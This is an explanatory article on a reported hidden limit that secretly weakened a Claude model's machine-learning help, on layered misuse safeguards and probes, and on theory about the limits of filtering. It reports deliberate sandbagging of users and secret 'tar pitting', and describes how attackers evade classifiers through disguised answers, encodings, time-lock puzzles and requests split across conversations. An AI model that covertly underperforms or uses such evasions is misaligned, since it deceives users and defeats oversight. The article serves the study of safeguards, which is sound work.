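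Many AI safety researchers would be most troubled that the system deliberately made the model underperform for its user, which the field calls sandbagging. Anthropic tests its models for sandbagging and treats it as a warning sign when a model does it on its own initiative. Forethought argues that the hidden limit plausibly also violated Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response".

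Anthropic could reply that the constitution is about the model, and that the surrounding system weakened the answers. This is technically correct but doesn't help customers much, since they only use the model and the system together. Anthropic could also reply that it had published the policy. This is a stronger argument, since a company trying to deceive its customers would be unlikely to describe its method in public. Still, users can't tell from a general notice in a long technical document which answers the company has weakened.

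### Why biology and cybersecurity got visible limits

Anthropic hid only the restriction on machine-learning work. Requests about viruses and software exploits produced a notice and a fallback. Critics asked why, if hidden safeguards are harder to get around, Anthropic didn't use them where a breach would do the most damage.

Anthropic's apology does not directly address the comparison, but two explanations are possible. First, secretly bad answers can be dangerous in themselves. If Claude quietly missed flaws in a hospital's software, the engineers who asked it to check would believe the software was safe. Second, a weakened answer may still contain something useful, which matters more with a weapon than with a training pipeline. These are decent reasons for visible limits in biology and cybersecurity. But the first also counts against hidden limits in machine learning, because a subtle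 error in training code can waste a lot of money and produce a model that behaves unpredictably.

The explanation closest to Anthropic's own words is that it ran out of time to build a visible safeguard that could withstand probing. If so, Anthropic hid the limit because its classifier wasn't ready, which is a weaker justification than arguing that secrecy suited this kind of risk.

### The reversal and its price

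Maxwell Zeff reported the change in *WIRED* in June 2026. According to Willison, Anthropic told Zeff that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like those in biology and cybersecurity.

In the system card's changelog for June 11, Anthropic recorded that it had rewritten section 1.5 to describe the fallback. It also removed a footnote about how reliably models with the earlier safeguards behave as intended, because the footnote was no longer relevant. Anthropic did not record in the changelog that the new section also leaves out the estimate of affected traffic.

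An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that after the reversal, users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. This fits the company's earlier reasoning that a visible safeguard needs a wider margin. Until it built something better, Anthropic had to choose between a narrow limit that users could not see and a broader one that they could. Most of its critics preferred the broader one, because they could at least tell when they were wrongly blocked and take the work to another model.

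Opinions differed on whether the reversal went far enough. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if competition was one of them. He considered the secrecy a serious mistake that the reversal had fixed. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

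### Effects on the model itself

Page 250 of the system card contains a less familiar objection to the hidden limit. Anthropic studies whether its models might have experiences or preferences that deserve moral consideration, which it calls model welfare. As part of this work, it had tracked two possible concerns about the limit.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The company compared the behavior to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in Mythos Preview. It then monitored outward signs of distress and internal probes, and found no increase in the released version compared with the model without the safeguard.

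The other concern was that the limit might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before launch but does not list them. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version of the limit but still expressed some concerns about it.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether a language model can be distressed, which the interviews can't establish. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. Apart from the welfare question, the prototypes show that trying to make a model slightly less helpful can disrupt its reasoning more broadly, so a developer can't assume that the damage will stay within the intended subject.

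### What the episode says about hidden changes elsewhere

Forethought concludes from the case that companies can change how a finished product behaves without changing the training they describe to the public in documents such as Claude's constitution. A model trained to be honest could become less honest whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question, and one trained to be impartial could start to favor a particular company or government. Forethought also worries that once companies have built the tools for this, governments could press them to use those tools for other purposes, as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

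The Fable 5 case is good evidence that such changes are technically feasible, since Anthropic released one in a commercial product. It is not evidence that any company uses them for political ends or that other developers have hidden limits. It also does not show how easily users could detect one, because critics learned about this limit from the system card and Anthropic announced its removal before anyone had much time to look for its effects. The quick reversal is encouraging, but public pressure worked because Anthropic had disclosed the policy.

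Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed changes of this kind, so that employees would have grounds to speak out if they saw one. That promise alone would not have ruled out the Fable 5 limit, because Anthropic disclosed it. Forethought therefore says companies should also prominently announce any conditional change. It also suggests a "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves, not just the model. It concedes that such pledges give rather weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

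### The restriction after June 2026

Anthropic has kept the restriction and extended it to at least one later model outside the Fable line. In the announcement of Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its safeguards were active during benchmark tests and that Opus 5 completed the frontier LLM development tasks they interrupted. The billing rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also mention classifiers for frontier LLM development.

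Requests blocked in Opus 5.5 now go to Opus 5, a much stronger model than Opus 4.8, which took the blocked requests in June. In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5's abilities in AI research and development comparable to those of Mythos 5. If that is right, users whose requests are blocked in Opus 5.5 can now get roughly the level of help that Anthropic withheld from Fable 5's users at launch. At least for users of Opus 5.5, the restriction delays access to a given level of help by a few months rather than preventing it.

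The examples of restricted work have changed slightly. The help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 no longer mentions pretraining pipelines and now includes writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. Because these are only examples, the change doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 helps with pretraining. The restriction has also become less prominent in the system cards. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card mentions biology and cybersecurity, but frontier LLM development appears in neither the summary nor the table of contents.

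Anthropic's stated reason has also changed. In June, its main reason was the pace of AI development, although the section on the hidden version, on page 250 of the system card, was already headed "competitive use safeguards". In the developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, the category covers requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. The documentation doesn't mention the pace of AI development, perhaps because a short technical reference may cite only the rule that a request breaks. But researchers who learn of the restriction there will find only the commercial reason, which is unlikely to reassure those who suspected that motive from the start.

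Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category, even when the model has produced no output, under rules it described as current in September 2026. It does the same for biology and for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The stated purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Attackers still learn that a request failed, but they have to pay for the refusal. Legitimate researchers also pay when they are blocked by mistake, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier.

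Despite the warning in June, the company defends the charge by saying that false positives are rare in these categories. The documentation refers to low "volumes" and the help page to low "rates", but neither gives a number. Few people ask about distributed training, so the number of errors would be small even if most flags were wrong. A machine-learning researcher would learn more from the share of harmless requests in that field that the classifier blocks.

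By contrast, Anthropic trained the limit on kernel optimization into version 5.2's weights. Users still cannot see it in any single answer, but it applies to every customer, so outside testers measure the same ability that everyone else gets.

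## How safeguards against misuse are built

Anthropic trains some protections against misuse into Fable 5 and runs others around the model. It calls this approach "defense in depth" and says that none of the mechanisms is a perfect defense on its own. For example, a security engineer who finds a flaw in her company's mail server might ask Fable 5 to write code that exploits it, so that she can persuade her managers to pay for a repair. Her request has to pass both kinds of protection before she gets an answer.

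### Protections trained into the model

A developer can start with the training data, using keyword lists and classifiers to find and remove documents on topics such as weapons development before the model learns from them. Prompts can't draw out knowledge the model never learned, and that knowledge stays missing even if someone steals the weights. Most later safeguards offer no protection once the weights are stolen, because they run on the developer's servers and a thief would run the model without them. Anthropic wrote in Mythos 5's system card that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unprotected biology skills, for instance by stealing the weights.

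Filtering the training data has serious drawbacks, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, explains that vaccine research and weapons work draw on much of the same knowledge. Removing all of it would make the model much less useful in science, medicine and security. Even after filtering, a model may work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts, and a user can supply missing knowledge in the request. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" a subject after training, but a little extra training can often restore the knowledge.

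Anthropic has another reason not to rely on this layer for Fable 5. The model shares its weights with Mythos 5, so the vetted researchers who use Mythos would also lose whatever Anthropic filtered out. Anthropic had more freedom with Opus 5, a cheaper model released in July 2026, and deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

The next layer is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on written examples of good refusals and good harmless answers, then rewards it for responses that people or another AI system prefer. Its strength is that the model can use everything it understands about a conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because its earlier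 answers had already put together part of the campaign.

But refusal training changes how a model tends to respond without removing its underlying knowledge. Jailbreaks can get past it, and anyone able to retrain the model can undo it, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) points out. Anthropic also can't train the shared weights to refuse all exploit writing, because defenders with access to Mythos 5 need that help. The decision about the engineer's request therefore depends mostly on the outer layers.

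For most other kinds of misuse, refusal training is the main safeguard against harmful answers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without outside safeguards and Fable 5 with its classifiers on single harmful requests across 16 policy areas. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5 probably did no better because its new classifiers cover only a few subjects.

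### Checks during the answer

Fable 5 has two automatic checks for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines both results to decide whether to block. Opus 5 has the same design. Its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A user could therefore trigger a fallback with a document she has never read.

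Because the checks continue while the model works, they can catch a task that starts as ordinary programming and turns into misuse, though they may catch it late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. By then, the model may have already done useful work for an attacker.

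If the engineer is using the Claude app, her flagged request goes to an Opus model, which has its own safeguards. Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, came with default cyber protections, and Anthropic runs classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models. Someone seeking help with such a weapon would therefore face a second safeguard after the fallback.

Access controls add reliable information about who is sending a request. Through the Cyber Verification Program, the engineer could get permission for work that the filters would otherwise stop. But identity checks can be hard to do well, and users can disguise their location to get around cruder controls such as blocking whole countries.

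### Monitoring and repair afterwards

A classifier checks one conversation at a time, so a patient attacker can divide a dangerous project into requests that look harmless separately and spread them over days. Monitoring a user's history can reveal the pattern later, but too late to stop the individual answers, and an attacker may also use several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers struggle to define suspicious behavior without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

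This kind of monitoring requires records. Fable 5 launched with a 30-day data retention policy, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists among users' complaints. Opus 5 has no such requirement.

When a developer finds misuse, it can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The Frontier Model Forum also lists a more experimental response called tar pitting, in which the system secretly slows down a persistent misuser or gives them useless answers. In its July 2025 paper, the Forum warned that such answers could badly mislead legitimate users if the system targeted the wrong people. The hidden limit in Fable 5 closely resembled tar pitting, but Anthropic applied it to a topic rather than to people it already suspected.

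The last of Anthropic's own layers is fixing jailbreaks after they are found. Anthropic expects people to find them, so it invites security researchers to report them and has promised that a team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Fixes can be effective against a known technique. After the Amazon report in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

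Some protections have to come from outside the company, since users can switch to another developer's unprotected model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore also argues for measures in the physical world and in supply chains. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whichever model the customer used.

### How a constitutional classifier learns what to block

Anthropic models its filters on what it calls constitutional classifiers. The constitution here is a set of written rules about which content in a field to allow or restrict. It is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

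Real conversations about making weapons are rare, and collecting thousands of them would take too long, so Anthropic generates much of the training material for its classifiers from the rules. For each rule, a language model can write many sample requests and answers, some restricted by the rule and some similar but allowed. The allowed examples matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

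Anthropic then adds training examples altered to resemble known jailbreaks, because a classifier trained only on blunt requests will probably miss a disguised one. For Fable 5's cyber classifier, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to mimic the jailbreaks that worried it most. Over several rounds, it then ran automated attackers against the classifier and added their attacks to the training data. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible.

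Finally, Anthropic trains a small language model on all these examples to score how likely content is to break the rules.

A written constitution makes a classifier easier to revise. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, it first rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. The company said it then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught the dangerous material. One weakness of this method is that synthetic examples may not resemble what people really ask. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

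### Judging the answer together with the request

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the first constitutional classifiers in 2025. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer without access to the request.

Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, found two general ways around this arrangement. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, so that the first classifier didn't recognize it. They could also get the model to word its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

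Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of these methods. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor advice. But the gap between the two results worried the researchers, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduced the model's accuracy less.

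The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. It first scores the request alone. As the model writes, it scores the growing answer in batches of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce one at a time. If the score crosses the threshold, the system blocks the rest of the answer. This required no special training, because the researchers used their existing request classifier to score answers too.

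The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now processed the answers as well as the requests. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at about half the previous rate per attempt, though that comparison is based on only two vulnerabilities in the new system and 13 in the old one.

### Why two stages cost less than one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on everything wastes most of the computation. A first check that uses little compute can avoid nearly all of that waste.

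Take some invented numbers. A probe costs 0.1% of the computing power that the main model uses, and it flags 3% of traffic. The classifier that examines the flagged traffic costs 30% of the main model's computing power wherever it runs. If flagged conversations are about as long as the rest, the total is:

0.1% + (3% × 30%) = 0.1% + 0.9% = 1.0%

Running the classifier on everything would cost 30%.

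With these numbers, the developer can use an oversensitive probe. If it flagged 6% of traffic, the total would rise only to 1.9%. Users also wouldn't notice most of the extra flags, because the second classifier would clear them.

A probe's misses are more serious, because requests it doesn't flag never reach the better classifier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe flags 98 of 100 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 95% of those. The system then stops about 93, while the classifier alone would have stopped 95 if it blocked the same share of all 100. A developer therefore has good reason to set the probe to flag far more requests than the developer expects to block.

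### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Cunningham and colleagues first built a two-stage system of language models. The first model used about a third as much computing power as the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. They set the first model's threshold so that it caught the vast majority of attacks collected in internal testing. The system needed 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier, partly because it used newer models and a more efficient setup.

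Even so, about 77% of the remaining cost came from the first stage, which had to read everything. Further savings had to come from there, so the researchers replaced the small language model with a linear probe. Their probe computes:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, taken from every layer of the model. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Claude already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds only a weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

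Training such a probe is difficult because each example is labeled only as a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before it is finished. Two conversations may begin identically before one becomes harmful. If the probe learned equally from every token, it would score their shared, harmless beginning as partly suspicious.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. They also weighted each position in the training loss in proportion to exp(z/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. The probe then learns mainly from the passages it scores highest. Training barely penalizes it for giving the opening of a harmful conversation a low score, but heavily penalizes it for giving a high score in a harmless conversation.

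In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The score for a flagged exchange is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe's score is included because its errors overlap less with the classifier's than those of two language-model classifiers overlap with each other. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends that layers of safeguards fail independently. The probe and classifier are only partly independent, however, because the researchers used the same kind of training data for both and took the experimental probe's labels from another constitutional classifier.

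Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which means it recorded what the system would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
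| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive design on the list. Relative to the original pair, the saving is about 29-fold. The 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the original pair in the table cost about as much as that system, the new design adds less than 1%.

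The refusal rate of one in 2,000 queries (0.05%) is far lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but slightly higher than the rates for two of the intermediate designs. In a separate comparison, the researchers' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, so scientists may have benefited less than other users from the change.

The figure also can't be used to predict how often Fable 5 will block people. The system in the study screened for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's launch classifiers used much the same technique to block a far wider range of requests.

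### Predicting how well a probe will work

A probe must be trained on the activations of the model it monitors, so each new model needs a new probe. Developers have had to train and compare many versions to learn how well a probe would work. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei looked for a way to predict this.

Researchers built six sets of paired texts that differ only in the words that decide whether a text is false, harmful or against a policy. One pair consists of a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes and the same question about stage money. The researchers then trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labeled examples.

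Wu and Wei measured a probe's error by how often it would rank a random harmless example above a random harmful one. A probe that guesses has an error of 0.5 and a perfect one has an error of 0. With plenty of labels, the error fell with the size of the monitored model according to a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

*N* is the number of parameters in billions, while *A* and *α* depend on the model family and the task. For the Qwen2.5 models on the task of judging whether statements were true, *A* was 0.15 and *α* was 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cut the error by about 14%, from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion.

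A second law describes what happens with fewer labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

*D* is the number of labels and *B* is another constant, 3,400 for this family. As *D* grows, the last fraction shrinks toward zero and the error approaches the lowest that the model's size allows. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best result, while the largest needed about 240.

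This is encouraging because it suggests that monitoring that takes little compute improves as models grow and needs fewer examples to set up. A developer might also need less time to add a probe for a newly discovered danger. But the benefit varied widely between model families. Doubling a model's size cut the error by 24% in one family and by only 7% in another.

When Wu and Wei fitted the laws to small models, they predicted the error of the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is useful for planning but fairly coarse when the best errors are around 0.05. Their measure also averages over all thresholds, whereas a working filter has to perform well at one very strict threshold to avoid blocking too many people. Their jailbreak examples came from public templates and simple encodings, so a developer can't use the laws to predict how a probe will fare against someone who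 studies it and adapts.

### The safety margin as a movable threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 cyber requests are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier might block 80 of them along with 50 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it might block 95, but also 600 harmless ones. Blocking more harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones creates a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

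Developers can choose the threshold in more than one sensible way. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues usually started from how many false alarms they could accept and set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic was concerned first with the harmful requests it might miss.

A developer can move the classifier's threshold without retraining it. To block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones, the developer has to improve the classifier so that it separates their scores more clearly. Anthropic says its August biology update did this, and that the boundary could move toward the dangerous end because the retrained classifier was better at subtle distinctions.

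### The four categories of cyber request

After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to separate:

- Prohibited use gives attackers far more than it gives defenders. It includes ransomware, other malicious software and the sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it, even though defenders regularly use a few of the techniques.
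- High-risk dual use covers much of the daily work of penetration testers, such as gaining entry to a system and writing exploits. Only the person's identity and authorization distinguish this work from an attack. Anthropic said it would block it until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use tends to help defense more than offense. Examples are examining systems that are open to the public and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic wants to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
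- Benign use includes secure programming, debugging, installing security updates and analyzing logs. Any block here is probably a false positive.

The engineer's request for an exploit belongs in the second category, so the system should block it even if everything she says about herself is true.

Searching for vulnerabilities was harder to classify. Anthropic rated a flaw low-risk if other widely available models could find it and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. But a request to check code looks the same in both cases, and nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone finds it. An exchange classifier can examine what the model finds, but applying the distinction would still require knowing what every rival model could find, which changes with each release. These difficulties may partly explain why Anthropic later allowed all users to search for vulnerabilities.

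### How OpenAI and Google build theirs

OpenAI and Google combine trained refusals with filters outside the model, much as Anthropic does. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of misuse, followed by action against abusers. With an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, so its system now resembles Anthropic's more closely than it did in 2025.

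Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first check at that time was a fast classifier that only determined whether a conversation was about biology. A second classifier then examined the biology conversations more closely. This design makes the first judgment easy and avoids blocking biologists just for discussing biology, but the second classifier has to process many conversations. Anthropic's probe is instead designed to detect harmful exchanges from the start. In practice, Fable 5's launch filter worked much like a topic filter, except that a match sent the user to a weaker model instead of triggering a closer check.

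OpenAI has also put more work into Astra's trained refusals. It says its own evaluation shows that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If that is right, OpenAI has reduced both kinds of error, which it couldn't have done just by moving the refusal threshold.

Safeguards on a commercial product protect only the traffic they cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in which OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

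Google (2026) likewise trains its models with examples and reinforcement learning, then adds safety filters and "conditional system instructions", which can steer the model in particular situations. Anthropic named altering a model's instructions as one of the methods for its hidden limit on Fable 5, so developers can use the same tool for an ordinary safeguard or a secret restriction.

The companies also differ in when they say they add protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some as part of normal development, before a model reaches the capability thresholds in its safety framework. OpenAI was similarly cautious in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It activated its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

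Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also lists machine-learning research as one of four areas in which the company thinks future models may pose severe risks, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google's concerns are therefore close to Anthropic's, but naming the risk doesn't commit Google to blocking customers who want help training a model.

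## What theory says about the limits of filtering

Theorists have proved, under several sets of assumptions, that no filter can block every forbidden answer and still let every permitted one through. Filtering systems like Fable 5's do not satisfy all of these assumptions, so the proofs may not apply to them.

### Judging what an output means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, no general procedure can tell from every program's code whether it has that behavior. Language models write programs, so no filter can correctly sort everything they might write into harmful and harmless.

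The proof uses a program that first runs a computation that may never finish, then does something harmful. The program does harm only if the computation finishes. A filter that judged all such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the filter's rule. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that do harm when run does not. Any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless texts.

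These results give little information about how often a real filter makes mistakes. Commercial models have a maximum output length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a perfect filter exists in principle even if nobody knows how to build it. Amer and colleagues also show that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks all forbidden text and blocks harmless text as rarely as one likes, although no general method can construct such filters for an undecidable rule.

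Perfect enforcement is also possible if the developer controls the computer a program runs on. A monitor that checks every action before it happens can stop exactly the harmful ones, if someone has listed them. This is useful for AI agents working inside a developer's own systems, but it does nothing about a user who copies the code and runs it elsewhere.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies even when outputs are limited in length. It assumes that a model can write its answer in any code the user chooses, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded. Any innocent-looking answer might then be an encoded forbidden text. A filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the code can't rule this out, so it can be certain of safety only by blocking everything.

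This argument assumes that the model reliably follows complicated encoding instructions, which the researchers conceded models did not always do in 2023. It also covers only filters that check the model's answers and nothing else. It therefore does not apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which also checks the request, or to its probes, which use the model's activations.

### Behavior that training suppresses without removing

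Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself, with no filter around it. They describe a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to each text, *P₋* and *P₊* are the probabilities the two parts would give, and *α* is the share of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Refusal training can make *α* tiny. But a model predicts what comes next from what it has already read, so each sentence typical of the bad part increases that part's influence. Wolf and colleagues proved that a prompt of this length, in sentences, is enough for the bad part to take over:

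length = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The constant *β* measures how easily a sentence distinguishes the two parts, and *ε* is how closely the model must approach the bad part's behavior. Because of the logarithm, making bad behavior much rarer provides little protection. If *β* is 10, within the 5 to 20 range the researchers estimated for Llama models, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only about 0.7 sentences. In an experiment with one Llama 2 model, about three sentences were enough to change its behavior.

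The theorem assumes that the model is such a mixture and that its bad part stays bad whatever the prompt. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness, with separately trained models standing in for the bad part, so they are weak evidence about help with weapons. The theorem also concerns how likely a model is to say something, and a model prompted into discussing a pathogen may still get the science wrong. An outside filter could recognize the prompt and block it, so if anything the result strengthens the case for having one.

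### A filter weaker than the model it guards

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examine outside filters, assuming that the filter runs much faster than the model. A developer with an equally powerful filter could use it as the model, but would then need a way to guard it.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message locked so that opening it takes a known amount of computation. In the classic version, the solver has to calculate

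r^(2^t) mod n

by squaring the number *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the prime factors of *n* and can take a shortcut. Ball and colleagues construct a model that finds such a puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it and obeys the hidden instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

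They prove a similar result for filters on outputs, including some that use more computation than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the proof assumes neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard for what is harmful. This assumption is more realistic for a business plan whose effects nobody can foresee than for a weapons recipe that any specialist would recognize.

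Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no such filter can guard. They admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, and they don't show that any commercial model resembles it. They argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to Claude. The proofs also don't cover filters that can read the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probes. The researchers conclude that safety judgment has to be part of the model, and a probe partly meets that requirement.

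In practice, a filter may also be less capable than the model it guards. Anthropic built the second stage of its research system from a small Claude model, and a larger model may understand a disguised request that the small one misreads. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that developers accept this gap partly because users won't wait for a slow check. The gap is less serious when a danger is easier to recognize than to produce. For example, a small classifier can tell that a conversation is about nerve agents without being able to plan a synthesis. It will struggle more with fine distinctions, and a developer can compensate by blocking the whole subject, though this also blocks legitimate users.

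In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested for the gap experimentally. As they gave their filters more computation, the share of harmful outputs fell and then leveled off above zero. But they identified harm largely by keywords, so the remaining share may partly reflect measurement error. Their filters were also much simpler than Anthropic's.

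### Intent that the text does not reveal

Even with the gap closed, the harmfulness of some requests would still depend on who sends them. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send this question in the same words and two of them intend harm. A filter that sees only the text, however intelligent, must either refuse everyone, including the 998 legitimate users, or help everyone, including the two who intend harm.

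An attacker can invent an explanation for any request, so Wybitul proposes that developers refuse dual-use questions by default and open each category to users with suitable credentials, such as a biosafety certificate. The filter then only has to recognize a question's subject, which is easier. Credentials are harder to fake than an explanation in a chat, but they can't guarantee that a qualified person has good intentions.

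### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A harmful project can also consist entirely of requests that deserve an answer. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as an example. Its separate functions can all be harmless, and someone who knows how they fit together could ask for each in a different conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) expresses the problem in logical notation, which in slightly simplified form is:

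(q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₙ) ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Several requests can together amount to a harm even if none of them does so alone. A filter that judges each request separately can therefore be right every time and still fail to prevent the harm. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that testing whether single answers are dangerous gives a false sense of safety, and that a proper defense will inevitably make models less useful to harmless users.

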